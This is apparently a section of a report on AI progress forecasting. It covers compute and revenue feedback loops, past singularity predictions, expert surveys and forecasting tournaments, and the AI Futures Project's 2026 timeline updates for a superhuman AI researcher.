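Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 then available. Revenue pays for chips, which developers use to improve their models, and better models bring in more revenue. This is also a feedback loop, but it runs through the supply of hardware and would speed up progress even if AI did no research.

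METR is confident only that growth in *training* compute isn't the explanation. Companies also use chips for experiments and for running agents, and Anthropic's total spending on compute has risen enormously. Epoch AI found that the yearly gain on its index had nearly doubled once before, around April 2024, when AI systems were doing very little AI research. The likely causes were reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

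Even if AI did cause most of the latest speedup, the loop may not sustain itself. Suppose a new coding agent makes researchers twice as productive and later agents bring no further gain. Progress speeds up once and then stays at the new pace. In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement brings the next one sooner. The two cases can look the same after a single year.

A period in which a company's total compute and research staff stopped growing, or grew no faster than before, would help show whether better AI or more chips was accelerating progress. If the time it takes to halve the compute needed to reach a fixed score keeps getting shorter during that period, say from three months to two and a half and then to two, better AI is producing the acceleration. If the halvings slow down as soon as growth in the supply of chips does, that growth was producing it. No company has published a series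 of these halving times alongside its total use of compute.

OpenAI nearly ran this test by accident in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by a further 59%. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so total chip use hardly changed. A better test may come when growth in AI budgets slows, which must happen within a few years unless AI has transformed the economy by then.

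### Dates that have come due

People have been putting dates on the singularity for sixty years, and several of those dates have passed.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | 30 years passed in 2023; outer limit still open |
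| Yudkowsky | 1996 | singularity in 2021 | wrong |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | open |

Four famous people are not a fair sample of forecasters, and a missed date is weak evidence about whether the event will ever happen. Vinge's forecast may prove to be only a few years early, which would be a good result for one made in 1993. The misses are stronger evidence against forecasting from hardware trends, as Vinge and Yudkowsky both did. Hardware kept improving, and supercomputers passed most estimates of the brain's computing power well before 2021, but greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive by the predicted dates.

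### Surveys and tournaments

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues have asked researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences when they expect machines to outperform people. The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each date in the table is when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

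| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | All jobs fully automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. The final column gives the best reason to distrust all of these forecasts. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, yet respondents expected machines to reach the job milestone about seventy years after the task milestone. Respondents can't have a settled view of the future if their answers depend this much on how the question is worded.

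The surveys also found that researchers took the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously but mostly did not expect a fast one. Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2016, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly right, 21% gave it about an even chance and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2022 and 2023, slightly more than half gave it at least an even chance. When asked separately in 2022 about machines "vastly better" than people at every profession, the median respondent gave a 10% chance of them existing within two years of high-level machine intelligence and a 60% chance within thirty.

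A 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, so most respondents doubted the simplest hardware argument, that more compute is enough. The result doesn't indicate when new methods might arrive. The meaning of "current approaches" also changes over time, since reasoning models would hardly have qualified two years earlier.

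Forecasters with a public record have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the 2022 tournament that Hadshar's superforecaster figures come from, and in 2025 it scored the questions that had resolved. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. In July 2025, two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that an AI would do so by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

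Epoch AI analysed 421 people's predictions for 2025 and found that the more enthusiastic forecasters were more accurate. Half of the 421 expected machines to surpass workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
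| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate at predicting the next year's benchmark scores than people who expected them later. Both groups could predict these scores, so a good record on benchmarks does little to show which group is right about the longer term. They disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about real work.

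### Forecasts at the end of 2026

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the most closely tracked recent forecast of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI takes over coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

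In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. Revenue had grown slightly faster than predicted, while coding scores and the speedup that AI gave to research had lagged. Progress on task length ran at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast model but 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

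Their own forecasts, now issued through the AI Futures Project, have moved back and forth. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, partly because task lengths were doubling faster and partly because Kokotajlo, impressed by a new model, lowered the task length he thought automating coding would require from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would, and they began to extrapolate from the speedup of programmers instead.

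METR's assessment then changed their minds again. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace about 1.7-fold. In August their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their methods produce these dates for the superhuman researcher:

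| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the research speedup gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

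The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on data from the same company. The full model also gives a later date when the group adds the assumption that AI's contribution in May was only 1.2-fold. METR found models weakest at judgment, so a straight-line extrapolation of that ability is especially uncertain. Still, the group had expected slower progress than METR found, so a wishful reading of the data does not explain the change well.

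Others who had been more sceptical have moved in the same direction. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel gave up an earlier view that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. That forecast depends on the gains carrying over to work that is harder to check, as Patel has argued they will.

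Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and led the chess study with the lowest estimate of r, remains more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Epoch AI attributes much of the disagreement between Erdil and Lifland to their different views on the value of benchmarks. Erdil can accept that scores will keep rising fast and still expect the economy to take much longer to automate. A 20% chance within about two years is still high for one of the best-known sceptics, and 2040 is earlier than the date most machine-learning researchers gave in 2023.
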